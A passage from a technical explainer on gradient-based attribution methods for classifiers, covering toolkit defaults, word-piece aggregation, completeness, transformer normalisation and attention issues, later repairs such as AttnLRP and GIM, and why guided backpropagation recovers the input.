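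Classifiers usually train on the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The gradient of this loss equals the gradient of p, divided by −p. For any one text, the two gradients therefore rank tokens by size in the same order but have opposite signs, so a positive entry in the loss gradient means that the loss rises. The loss gradient also shrinks when the model is confident and correct. In the two-class case it is scaled by a factor of 1 − p, which is 0.083 for the film review.

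This explains why Denil and colleagues inverted the predicted label before computing the loss. With the opposite label, the factor becomes p instead of 1 − p, which for the film review means 0.92 instead of 0.08, so confident predictions produce a strong signal.

Toolkits differ in which model output they differentiate. ferret, a toolkit for explaining text classifiers, uses logits, and LXT, a library for transformers, uses the class logit in its BERT example. For Xplique, a library mainly for images, time series and tables, *Guided Backpropagation* recommends the layer before softmax. For Inseq, a toolkit for models that generate text, *Attribution Methods* refers to the value after softmax, though users can substitute another function. Interpreto, another text toolkit, allows either a class logit or a token probability. Two toolkits can therefore rank the words of the same text differently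 under the same method name.

### From word pieces to words

When a tokeniser splits a word, each piece gets its own score, and the method used to combine these scores can change the word's rank. Suppose the pieces "Kr" and "usty" from the earlier example score 0.6 and −0.5, and the unsplit word "Is" scores 0.3. Adding the pieces gives "Krusty" 0.1 and averaging them gives 0.05, so "Is" ranks higher either way. Taking the score with the largest absolute value and keeping its sign gives "Krusty" 0.6, which ranks it above "Is".

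Adding the scores of a word's pieces suits gradient times input, because the total over the text stays the same and the word's score is still the first-order estimate of the effect of setting all its pieces to zero together. When scores cannot be negative, adding tends to give higher scores to words that the tokeniser splits into many pieces, such as rare names. Averaging avoids this, but it can give a low score to a word with one decisive piece and several unimportant ones.

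To combine the scores of a word's pieces, Inseq's *aggregation functions* by default keep the attribution score with the largest absolute value, including its sign. They multiply the model's probabilities. Multiplying is correct for a generated word, because the word's probability is that of its first piece times that of each later piece given the ones before it.

The order of the steps also matters. If two pieces have the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), taking the L2 norm of each and adding the results gives 2, but adding the vectors before taking the norm gives 0. The second order lets the pieces cancel, which is unjustified because their embeddings need not move in the same direction.

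Many models add marker tokens at the start or end of a text. These belong to no word but receive attribution scores like any other token. Leaving them out of a heat-map is reasonable, but the displayed scores may then no longer add up to the output. Translation models can also need a marker for the target language. Inseq's *Attributing Multilingual MT Models* advises users to disregard the probability of that marker, because the user chooses it, not the model.

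### What Captum returns

Captum works with models written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and offers the three methods as Saliency, InputXGradient and GuidedBackprop. Each returns an array of the same shape as its input, so the user has to choose how to combine each word's values into one score. Captum differentiates whatever the user's model function returns, which is a probability if that function ends in softmax.

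Captum's Saliency returns absolute values unless the user sets the "abs" option to False. InputXGradient returns signed products, and GuidedBackprop also keeps the signs. The first three rows below show the output and the results of two common aggregations for a token with the gradient (3, −3, 0.1, −0.1) and the embedding (1, −1, 0, 0). The last row applies to a network with no ReLU modules.

| Captum class | Vector returned | Mean | L2 norm |
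|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, default | (3, 3, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.55 | 4.24 |
| Saliency, abs=False | (3, −3, 0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 4.24 |
| InputXGradient | (3, 3, 0, 0) | 1.50 | 4.24 |
| GuidedBackprop, no ReLU modules | (3, −3, 0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 4.24 |

The same averaging code therefore computes a mean of absolute values for Saliency and a signed mean for GuidedBackprop. Unless the user sets the absolute-value option so that the two match, part of the difference between the methods will come from the signs.

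Toolkits built on Captum inherit its defaults. ferret passes embeddings to Captum and then sums the output over the entries of each token. By default, its "Gradient" explainer multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so the sum is their dot product, and "(x Input)" is added to the explainer's name. If the user turns the multiplication off, ferret calls Saliency instead and sums absolute values, so every score loses its sign unless the user also changes the "abs" option.

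ferret's code contains another default that is easy to miss. The function that computes the scores explains the class with index 1 unless the user names another. In a two-class sentiment model where index 1 means "positive", a user who calls it directly on a negative review will get an explanation of the class that the model rejected. For gradient times input, the words that drove the negative verdict may then have negative scores.

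### Guided backpropagation without ReLU modules

To run guided backpropagation, Captum searches the model's modules, the components that PyTorch keeps in a list, for those of type torch.nn.ReLU. It gives each one a hook, a small function that applies the guided rule at that ReLU during the backward pass. The rest of the backward pass is unchanged, and Captum removes the hooks when it finishes.

A programmer can also apply ReLU by calling the function torch.nn.functional.relu, which does the same arithmetic without creating a module. Captum then has nothing to attach a hook to, so its developers ask users in the documentation to make sure that every ReLU is a module.

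For the three-word network from the previous section, GuidedBackprop gives word scores of (2, 4, 0) if the programmer writes the ReLUs as modules. If the programmer writes them as function calls, it gives the plain gradient, (2, 4, −5). Both versions compute the same output for every text, but the third word appears irrelevant in the first heat-map and has the largest score by magnitude in the second.

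The same thing happens in a network that uses GELU or SiLU and has no ReLU modules. Captum finds nothing to change and returns the plain signed gradient as the guided backpropagation result. The code checks that the model is a PyTorch module but not that it found a ReLU module. It prints a message beginning "Setting backward hooks on ReLU activations" before it searches for ReLU modules, so the message appears even when there are none.

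This affects many text models. BERT uses GELU, and LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* shows SiLU in what it calls the standard feedforward block of large language models. An easy first check is an open-weight model's configuration file, which usually names the activation function. A more direct check is to run GuidedBackprop and Saliency with abs=False on the same text. If every entry matches, the guided rule has almost certainly changed nothing.

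Captum's default settings make the problem harder to notice because Saliency returns absolute values and GuidedBackprop returns signed ones. Their means therefore differ, as the table above shows, and a user could easily mistake this for a difference between the methods. The L2 norm ignores signs, so it gives identical scores. If a benchmark on a GELU network shows a gap between the two methods under the mean but not under the L2 norm, this suggests that both computed the same gradient.

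A model may also contain a few ReLU modules among other activation functions, for example in a classification layer added to a GELU transformer. GuidedBackprop then removes negative signals only at those modules and uses ordinary backpropagation elsewhere. The result differs from plain saliency, so the comparison above would not reveal that the guided rule was applied to only a small part of the network.

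In *GuidedGradCam on EfficientNet*, a 2021 thread on the PyTorch forum, a user ran into this with an image classifier. Captum's GuidedGradCam, which combines guided backpropagation with a coarser heat-map, gave strange pictures. The user found that the network contained no ReLU modules, only Swish, another name for SiLU. The user replaced Swish with ReLU and got a black square, then retrained the network with ReLU and got a similar result.

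The only person who replied traced the poor pictures to how the user converted scores into an image, and rescaling the scores fixed the display. Nobody answered the question about Swish. The attempted remedy was also flawed because swapping the activation function produces a different network. Its weights no longer suit the new function unless it is retrained, and then the heat-map explains a new model instead of the original one.

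The guided rule can be extended to GELU in more than one way. Nie and colleagues' formula removes negative signals and then multiplies by the activation function's derivative, whereas Captum's hook removes them after the multiplication. For ReLU the order makes no difference, because the derivative is either 0 or 1. GELU's derivative at an input of −1 is about −0.08, so an incoming signal of 1 would leave as −0.08 under Nie and colleagues' order and as 0 under Captum's. An incoming signal of −1 would leave as 0 under Nie and colleagues' order and as 0.08 under Captum's. Anyone reporting "guided backpropagation" on a GELU network therefore needs to specify the rule.

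Some text toolkits avoid the issue by not offering guided backpropagation. Inseq's *gradient attribution* imports eight methods from Captum, but not this one. Interpreto does not list it among its gradient methods either.

EvalxNLP, a toolkit for comparing explanations of text classifiers, offers guided backpropagation. Its *Explainers* page says the method ignores negative gradients during the backward pass, which gives "sharper and more focused explanations", and does not mention ReLU. Its *Explaining* page says users can load any text classifier from Hugging Face, an online collection of models, and uses a sentiment classifier from a BERT-derived model family as its example. Neither page warns that the standard guided rule has no effect in a network without ReLU.

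## What mathematics shows about the gradient and gradient times input

The gradient times input scores add up to the output for the three-word network, but not for the film review "never a dull moment". Calculus explains both results and also shows that in a transformer the scores can add up to zero whatever the output is.

### Why the scores can add up to the output

Take a network that has no biases and uses only ReLU. Multiplying the input by a positive number a multiplies every weighted sum in the first layer by a. ReLU keeps the factor, because ReLU(a·z) = a·ReLU(z) when a is positive, so the factor passes through every layer to the output:

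f(a·x) = a·f(x)

Doubling the three-word input from (3, 1, 1) to (6, 2, 2), for example, doubles the output from 5 to 10. Now differentiate both sides with respect to a, and set a to 1. By the chain rule, the left side becomes the sum of every input entry times its derivative:

Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = f(x)

The left side is the total of the gradient times input scores, so completeness holds wherever the gradient exists.

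The argument fails for networks with biases, because biases stay the same when the input doubles. Near any given text, a ReLU network with biases is a linear function plus a constant, and gradient times input leaves out the constant. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) accounts for this constant by giving each bias its own score, the bias times the gradient with respect to it.

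In the shortened review "a dull moment", the words score 0.33, −1.00 and 0.13, a total of −0.53, but the logit is −1.53. The missing −1.00 comes from the bias of unit A. About two-thirds of the negative logit is therefore not attributed to any word, and a heat-map of the words doesn't show that this part is missing.

Completeness also fixes only the total, so scores of 5, 0 and 0 for the three-word network would satisfy it too. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) defines a stricter property, Sensitivity-n, which requires that for every group of n inputs, the scores add up to the fall in output when all n are set to zero. Completeness is the case where n is the total number of inputs.

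In the three-word network, setting words 1 and 3 to zero lowers the output by 1, which matches the sum of their scores, 6 and −5. Setting words 1 and 2 to zero lowers it by 9, although their scores add up to 10. Ancona and colleagues proved that neither gradient times input nor any of the four related methods they studied can satisfy the property for every group size unless the model behaves linearly, since one number per input cannot express how the inputs interact.

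One text model, a shallow network trained on film reviews, was close to linear, in effect adding up the evidence word by word. All the methods gave equivalent scores for this network, and the scores predicted the effect of removing random groups of words almost perfectly.

### Four methods that can be one calculation

Ancona and colleagues also show how closely gradient times input is related to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. All three multiply the input by a signal from a backward pass, and they differ only in the factor they apply at each activation function g. If z is the value that enters the function, and z̄ is the value there for a chosen reference input, the factors are:

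- gradient times input: the slope of g at z
- LRP: g(z) / z
- DeepLIFT: (g(z) − g(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

DeepLIFT then multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference instead of by the input itself.

For ReLU, g(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. This gives the known equivalence between LRP and gradient times input. In a network without biases, an all-zero reference makes every z̄ zero, so DeepLIFT's factor equals LRP's.

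Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two. With a zero reference, it gives the same result as the other three methods in a bias-free ReLU network, because scaling the input leaves the gradient unchanged and the average therefore equals the gradient at the input. Since all four methods are equivalent on such a network, their agreement doesn't confirm the result.

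The methods give different results with other activation functions. For GELU, LRP multiplies the signal by g(z)/z, which equals the normal probability Φ(z). At z = −1, LRP passes back 0.16 of the signal, while the gradient passes back −0.08 and reverses its sign. The methods also differ when the network multiplies signals together. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT lost completeness in LSTMs, whose gates multiply one signal by another. Transformers also contain many such products.

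### Saturation

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the ReLU is inactive and the gradient is 0, so both saliency and gradient times input give x a score of 0. Yet setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Scoring the biases as well does not reveal the problem, because the constant 1 outside the ReLU gets a score of 1 and the scores still sum to the output.

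DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give x a score of 1 here if the reference is zero. For integrated gradients, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is the average slope, 0.5, times the value of x, 2.

If all the inputs to a network without biases grow by the same factor, its output grows by that factor too, so it cannot level off. But a single word can still score zero when the output depends on it. Suppose two words have positive inputs x1 and x2, and the network computes ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2), which equals the smaller of the two. At (3, 1) the output is 1 and the gradient is (0, 1), so the gradient times input scores are 0 and 1. These scores satisfy completeness, but setting either input to zero lowers the output to 0.

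Occlusion, which removes one word at a time, has a related weakness. Suppose a review contains two words of praise and either is enough for a positive verdict, as in f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) with both inputs at 1. Removing either word alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Occlusion, saliency and gradient times input all give both words a score of 0. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a word is irrelevant, particularly in a text that makes the same point several times.

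In one sentence, Li and colleagues found low saliency at "hate" even though the first clause decided the verdict. Saturation could explain this, but they did not test for it, and the mathematics cannot show how often trained text models saturate.

### Moving the zero point

Gradient times input also depends on where zero lies on the input's scale. For the function f(x) = 2x, the input x = 1 gets a score of 2 × 1 = 2. If we add 10 to every input and change the function to 2x − 20, every case still gets the same output. But the input that was 1 is now 11, so its score rises to 2 × 11 = 22, while its saliency stays at 2.

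Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed this with two versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1. The other took values from −1 to 0, and its first-layer biases were adjusted so that both versions gave identical outputs, with 98.3% accuracy. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each produced the same heat-map for both versions, but gradient times input did not.

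They then chose a different shift for each pixel so that the gradient times input map for a digit showed a drawing of a cat. Anyone would notice the cat, but they point out that it is unclear how someone would detect the same manipulation in a language model.

The score of 22 correctly measures how much the output falls when the shifted input is set to zero. But zero on the new scale corresponds to −10 on the old one, and neither value necessarily means that the input is absent.

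This matters for text because nothing in training ties the zero vector to absence. In the film classifier, subtracting 1 from both entries of every embedding and adding 2 to unit A's bias leaves every verdict unchanged. The scores for "never a dull moment" change as follows:

| Token | Original score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| never | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| a | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| dull | 0.95 | 0.45 |
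| moment | 0.10 | −0.40 |

After the shift, "a" and "moment" appear to count against a positive verdict, although the two classifiers agree on every review anyone could write.

The problem goes away if each embedding is measured from a reference that moves with the embedding table, such as the average embedding or the embedding of a particular token. Any shift then changes the word and the reference equally, so their difference stays the same. But the score still depends on which reference is chosen. A score measured from a blank token estimates the effect of replacing the word with a blank, while one measured from the average embedding estimates the effect of replacing the word's embedding with that average.

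### When the total has to be zero

The calculus behind completeness also shows that if scaling the input by a factor *a* scales the output by *aᵏ*, the gradient times input scores add up to *k* times the output.

| Effect of doubling the input | Total of the scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output doubles | f | ReLU network without biases |
| Output stays the same | 0 | Layer normalisation |
| Output quadruples | 2f | Product of two linear functions without biases |

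The middle row is the problem for transformers. Doubling a token's vector also doubles the standard deviation that layer normalisation divides by, so the result stays the same except for the effect of ε, a small constant that software adds to the variance to prevent division by zero.

BERT builds the input for each token by adding three vectors: one for the word or word piece, one for its position, and one for the segment of text it belongs to. Their sum, e, goes straight into a layer normalisation, and the rest of the network receives only the normalised result. If we ignore ε, doubling e for one token cannot change the output, so

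e · ∂f/∂e = 0

This holds for each token separately. If one computes gradient times input at BERT's summed embeddings and adds up the products for each token, the result is zero for every word of every text.

The result does not carry over to the word embedding alone. Doubling only that part changes the direction of the sum, which normalisation does not undo. Write w for the word embedding, p for the position embedding and s for the segment embedding. All three have the same gradient because BERT simply adds them, so

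w · ∂f/∂e = −(p + s) · ∂f/∂e

The word's score is usually not zero, but it is exactly the opposite of the combined score of its position and segment.

We can check this with three-entry vectors. Let the word embedding be (1, 1, −1) and the position embedding (1, −1, −1), with no segment embedding. Their sum is (2, 0, −2), which normalises to about (1.22, 0, −1.22). Take the first entry, 1.22, as the output. Its gradient with respect to each embedding is about (0.10, −0.20, 0.10), so gradient times input is about −0.20 for the word and +0.20 for the position, and the total is 0.

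The split between word and position is also partly arbitrary. Adding a fixed vector to every word embedding in BERT and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves their sums unchanged, so every output stays the same. In the example, adding (0, −2, 0) to the word embedding and subtracting it from the position embedding changes the word's score from −0.20 to +0.20. This is the same shift problem as before, except that no bias needs adjusting.

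Saliency scores aren't meant to add up to a total, but normalisation still affects them. If doubling e leaves the output unchanged, it halves the gradient, because any fixed change to e is then half as large relative to e. Tokens whose summed embedding vectors are short therefore tend to get higher saliency, even though the length of the vector doesn't affect the output.

Many later language models place the normalisation inside each block, and a residual connection carries the block's input around the normalisation and adds it to the block's result. Doubling the embeddings can then change the model's output, so the total of gradient times input need not be zero. But the gradient that flows back through a normalised branch still adds nothing to this total, which comes entirely from the gradient that flows back along the residual connection.

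### Normalisation and attention in trained transformers

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the effect of normalisation with ε included. They call completeness "conservation" and check it one component at a time. Across a layer normalisation, the total of the scores shrinks by a factor of

ε / (ε + variance)

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 survives.

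Attention distorts the total differently. Each token's vector affects an attention head's output both as part of the weighted sum and through the attention weights, and the gradient adds the two effects.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, illustrate the double counting with single numbers. When x = 3, the product of 4x and 5x is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting x to zero lowers the result by 180, but gradient times input gives 360 because it credits each factor with the whole product, as in the last row of the table above.

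Softmax makes real attention less regular than this. Ali and colleagues show that the error depends on the covariance between the scores that set the attention weights and the token vectors. Gradient times input overstates a head's contribution if the head gives more weight to tokens that push the output up, and understates it if the head gives more weight to tokens that push the output down.

In two trained transformers, one that classifies the sentiment of film-review sentences and one that classifies handwritten digits, the gradient times input scores added up to totals far from the models' outputs. For the digit model, the totals and outputs were almost anticorrelated, so a higher output tended to go with a lower total.

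Their repair treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. In PyTorch, it only requires adding "detach", which stops gradients, in two places and then running gradient times input as usual.

In the three-entry example, holding the divisor constant changes the gradient to about (0.41, −0.20, −0.20). The word's score changes sign, from −0.20 to 0.41, and the position now scores 0.82. Together, the two scores make up the output of 1.22. The split between them is still arbitrary, because moving (0, −2, 0) from the position embedding to the word embedding would swap their scores.

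Ali and colleagues tested the repair on seven text datasets. They started with a text made only of "unknown" tokens, restored the original tokens from highest-scoring to lowest, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. The results below are areas under the curve of that probability, where higher is better.

| Scores used | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film-review sentences | Hate speech in tweets |
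|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 |
| Normalisation divisor held constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 |
| Both held constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 |

Using both repairs together gave the best result on all seven datasets, and most of the gain came from normalisation. In the second row, gradient times input ranked words far better than chance even in models where its totals were badly wrong. The ranking can therefore still be useful when completeness fails, but a score cannot be read as a share of the output.

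Holding the attention weights constant makes the repaired scores omit any effect a word has on the output by changing how much attention other words receive. In the table, this part of the repair slightly lowered the IMDB result when used alone. The repaired signal is also no longer the true gradient, so it does not describe how the output responds to a small change in an embedding.

### Later repairs

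*AttnLRP* (Achtibat et al., 2024) lets the signal through the attention weights but divides it by the number of factors wherever the network multiplies signals that depend on the same input. With two factors, each gets half, which corrects the 360 in the example to 180. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient version of the method as the input times a modified gradient, which still takes only one backward pass.

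Activation functions also need a rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of the repair by Ali and colleagues left out the activation layer inside the feedforward blocks. LRP's usual rule passes an activation's score back unchanged. For GELU, this multiplies the signal by Φ(z), which is never negative, so the activation cannot flip the signal's sign.

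Mehri and colleagues combine such rules to restore completeness across a whole transformer, provided the biases also receive scores. Their method, LibraGrad, holds attention weights and normalisation divisors constant, treats GELU as its input times a constant, and halves the gradient where a feedforward layer multiplies two branches. In their tests, the average gap between the output and the total score fell from 11.0 with ordinary gradients to 0.0 with LibraGrad.

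All their experiments used image models. Across seven of these, they removed the highest-scoring parts of each image first and measured how much the classifier's predictions degraded. Plain gradient times input scored 30.7, little better than the 25.4 for removal in random order, and the repair raised it to 45.1. But on a set of medical X-rays, tested with a different model, the repair lowered the score from 25.5 to 21.6.

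They also removed parts of the repair from their strongest method, which combines scores from every layer. On one model, the method scored 74.1 with the full repair, 68.0 without the attention rule, 55.3 without the normalisation rule, and 63.6 without either. Applying only the attention rule was therefore worse than applying neither. Leaving out the bias scores lowered the result only slightly, to 73.9.

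Edin and colleagues add a correction for saturation inside attention. Suppose two tokens carry the same information and each has an attention weight of 0.5. Lowering the matching score of one shifts weight to the other, and the output barely changes. In symbols, let a_j be a token's matching score, s_j its attention weight, and g_j the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Then

∂f/∂a_j = s_j · Σ_k s_k · (g_j − g_k)

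If every token with a substantial weight has the same g, the differences vanish and so does the gradient. The two words of praise had the same problem, but here softmax causes it. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input, though the count depends on the thresholds they chose.

Their method, GIM, computes the backward pass as if softmax had spread its weights more evenly. Tokens with different values of g then get more weight in the sum, which restores part of the gradient. GIM also treats normalisation divisors as constants and halves the backward signal at products. Edin and colleagues developed it mainly to locate important components inside language models, but they also tested it on input tokens.

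The next table gives their results for Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from 2024. The measure is comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's output drops after high-scoring tokens are removed, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions) | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
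| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Film reviews | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Tweets | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Both repaired methods, AttnLRP and GIM, are clearly ahead of gradient times input on every dataset and differ little from each other. The pattern was similar for most of the other models. One exception was Qwen-2.5 3B on tweets, where gradient times input reached 0.73, GIM 0.72 and AttnLRP 0.66.

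Most of GIM's lead comes from the halving and normalisation rules, which follow most directly from the scaling argument, and little comes from the new softmax rule. On BoolQ with a smaller Llama model, GIM scored 0.69. Removing the softmax rule lowered the score only to 0.68, while removing the halving rule lowered it to 0.45 and removing the normalisation rule lowered it to 0.36.

Integrated gradients is complete in theory, relative to its reference, yet it does only slightly better than gradient times input in the table. Completeness could still matter, because integrated gradients may not have been complete in practice. Mehri and colleagues found that, with the usual 50 steps along the path, it missed completeness by an average of 6.2 on their image models, against 8.3 for gradient times input.

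Neither correction is exact. Edin and colleagues call the halving rule an oversimplification because a component may affect one factor more than the other. They also note that the softmax rule estimates the effect of changing several attention scores together, so it is unsuitable for measuring the effect of changing just one.

### What softmax leaves undetermined

The repairs change how the signal travels back from the logit but leave open whether a single logit is the right place to start. Adding the same quantity to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this quantity can be any function of the input, and that its gradient is then added to every logit's gradient.

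Suppose a programmer changes the film classifier by adding ten times the second embedding entry of the fourth token to both logits. The probabilities stay the same for every review, because both logits shift by the same amount. For "never a dull moment", the logits become 3.2 and 0.8, still 2.4 apart, and the probability of a positive verdict remains 0.92. But "moment" now has by far the highest saliency, and its gradient times input score rises from 0.10 to 2.10, more than twice the score of "never".

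The added function cancels when we differentiate the probability, the loss or the gap between two logits. But the gradients of the probability and the loss have another weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a very small, very rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient a great deal while hardly changing its value. In general, someone who controls a model can make its gradients misleading without changing its predictions.

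This result proves what is possible, but it is little evidence about models that nobody has tampered with. Training on the usual loss constrains only the differences between logits, so an ordinary model could in principle add a large common function to every logit. But Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of ordinary image classifiers look orderly when they could be arbitrary. They suggest that the logits also happen to reflect how typical an image is of its class.

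To test this, they trained image classifiers to strengthen or weaken that link. They then deleted the pixels with the smallest gradients, which should barely affect classification if gradients mark what matters. Classifiers with the stronger link did better on this test. Surprisingly, their gradients also identified the pixels that were unimportant to an ordinary classifier better than that classifier's own gradients did. This suggests that a good-looking gradient map can reflect the structure of the data more than the model's decision. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for explanation. The experiment used only small photographs, so it is more a reason for caution with text models than direct evidence about them.

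### Two results on what scores can reveal

A feature can have a large gradient even if the model did not use it. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), Shah and colleagues found that the gradients of normally trained image classifiers could badly fail to highlight the features that distinguished the classes. The gradients of classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to the input did much better. They also proved that the gradients of a standard network with one hidden layer do not single out the informative part of each input in a simplified dataset where that part varies from case to case.

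In the film classifier, for example, "a" has the same saliency as "never", because a negation in the position of "a" would have counted just as much. The gradient shows where evidence would have an effect, even at positions that contain no evidence. Multiplying by the embedding helps in this example because the embedding of "a" has small entries, but that depends on the zero point of the embeddings.

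*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024) proves a broader negative result about methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, the scores from such a method can be no better than random guessing for inferring certain facts about how the model behaves when a feature changes.

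The theorem does not directly cover saliency or gradient times input, because neither is complete for neural networks in general. Gradient times input is complete for ReLU networks without biases, but considering only those networks excludes many of the functions that a rich class would contain. Being outside the theorem is no advantage for either method, because in the saturation example an input scores zero even though removing it eliminates the whole output. The theorem matters mainly for the repairs, because it shows that restoring completeness is not enough to make scores a reliable guide to what a model would do if a word changed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first stating exactly what one wants to know about the model and then, where possible, running it on changed inputs to find out.

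## What mathematics shows about guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation does not compute the gradient of a network's output, so the calculus that determines the sum of the gradient times input scores does not apply to it. The main result about it uses probability. Nie and colleagues proved that in a convolutional network with random weights and many filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class the user asks about. The map is therefore a recognisable picture even though the network has learned nothing.

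### Why a random network returns its input

A convolutional network slides small sets of weights, called filters, across an image, so each hidden unit receives input from only a small patch. The network in the proof has one hidden convolutional layer with ReLU and an output layer that computes one logit per class. Every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

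For a patch y, guided backpropagation sends back the sum

Σ_i ReLU(V_i) · w_i, over the filters i that are active on y

where w_i is a filter and V_i is the weight from its unit to the chosen logit. The plain gradient is the same sum with V_i in place of ReLU(V_i).

For the patch (1, 0) and eight filters of length 1 spaced 45 degrees apart, only three filters are active: (0.71, 0.71), (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71). If the logit of class A gives them weights of 1, −2 and 1, and the logit of class B gives them −1, 2 and −1, the plain gradients are (−0.59, 0) for A and (0.59, 0) for B. These are opposite, as they should be for opposite logits. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights and gives (1.41, 0) for A and (2, 0) for B. Both point in the same direction as the patch, so the two maps are identical after rescaling for display.

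These weights make the sideways parts cancel exactly. With random weights the cancellation is approximate and improves as the number of filters grows, for two reasons:

1. ReLU(V_i) is never negative, and its average is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. The active filters therefore combine with positive weights on average, for every class.
2. An active filter always has a positive component along the patch, while its sideways components are equally likely to point either way and so cancel out. If inactive filters count as zero, the average filter is c/√(2π) times y/‖y‖, the patch scaled to length 1.

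V_i and w_i are independent, so the average term is the product of their averages, c²/(2π) · y/‖y‖, which does not depend on the class. Adding up the overlapping patches then rebuilds the image if all patches have roughly the same length.

For the plain gradient, V_i averages to 0, so the patch direction cancels and saliency returns noise. This noise accurately reflects the network, because a random network's logits depend randomly on the pixels.

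DeconvNet also returns noise in this network. It keeps only positive signals but includes the inactive filters, and all the filters average to zero. With max-pooling, the recorded positions of the maxima mostly belong to active units, so DeconvNet also recovers the image, though never perfectly.

To keep the error below ε, the network needs at most about p/ε² filters, where p is the number of weights in each filter. This estimate leaves out some other factors. A filter covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, so keeping the error below 0.1 requires at most thousands of filters.

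The result therefore requires small filters. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit receives the whole image, so p is the number of input values. Nie and colleagues tested such a network, with 70,000 hidden units, on a photograph of a cat shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. The network's guided backpropagation map was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

### Deeper and trained networks

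Nie and colleagues extend the result to deeper random networks by arguing that the signals reaching the first layer are again approximately independent, with mean zero. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, point out that once the guided rule has acted on the upper layers of a deep network, the backward signal tends to resemble the activations below it, so the two are no longer independent. They prove that this resemblance improves the recovery of the input under conditions that wide random layers roughly meet. They also show that the weights need not follow a normal distribution, as long as every direction is equally likely.

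Training breaks these assumptions, so the argument for trained networks is less rigorous. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns activate few units and disappear from the map. That explains why guided maps of trained networks resemble outline drawings, often with the background missing.

The second part concerns the fully connected layers near the output. Nie and colleagues compared two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, and found that their incoming weights had very similar histograms. They conclude that all units in that layer have nearly the same guided map. The map for a class is a weighted average of these maps, with no negative weights, so it is nearly the same too.

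Similar histograms alone do not establish this, because two units can have the same collection of weights attached to different inputs. The step also depends on the kind of averaging that random weights provide and trained weights may not, so the experiments are more persuasive than the derivation.

In their largest experiment, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and computed maps for two randomly chosen classes per image. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for saliency than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. The small distance for guided backpropagation is the more informative result, because a map that hardly changes with the class cannot explain why the network chose one class over another. The large distance for saliency does not show that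 its maps are informative, since two maps of pure noise are also far apart.

They also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a military fur hat. The saliency map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps barely changed. This is only one image, and a slight alteration may leave most of the network's early processing intact, so part of a faithful map could also stay the same.

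The most informative experiment mixed trained and random layers. As more of the convolutional layers were given trained weights, the guided map lost more of the background. Once all of them had trained weights, using trained rather than random dense layers made almost no difference to the map. A network with random dense layers classifies at chance, so the map was nearly the same whether or not the network could classify.

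In a trained network, a guided backpropagation map depends on the patterns that the convolutional layers detect, but it doesn't contain information about which class each pattern supports. The network's decision also depends on these patterns, so Nie and colleagues go too far in concluding that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions.

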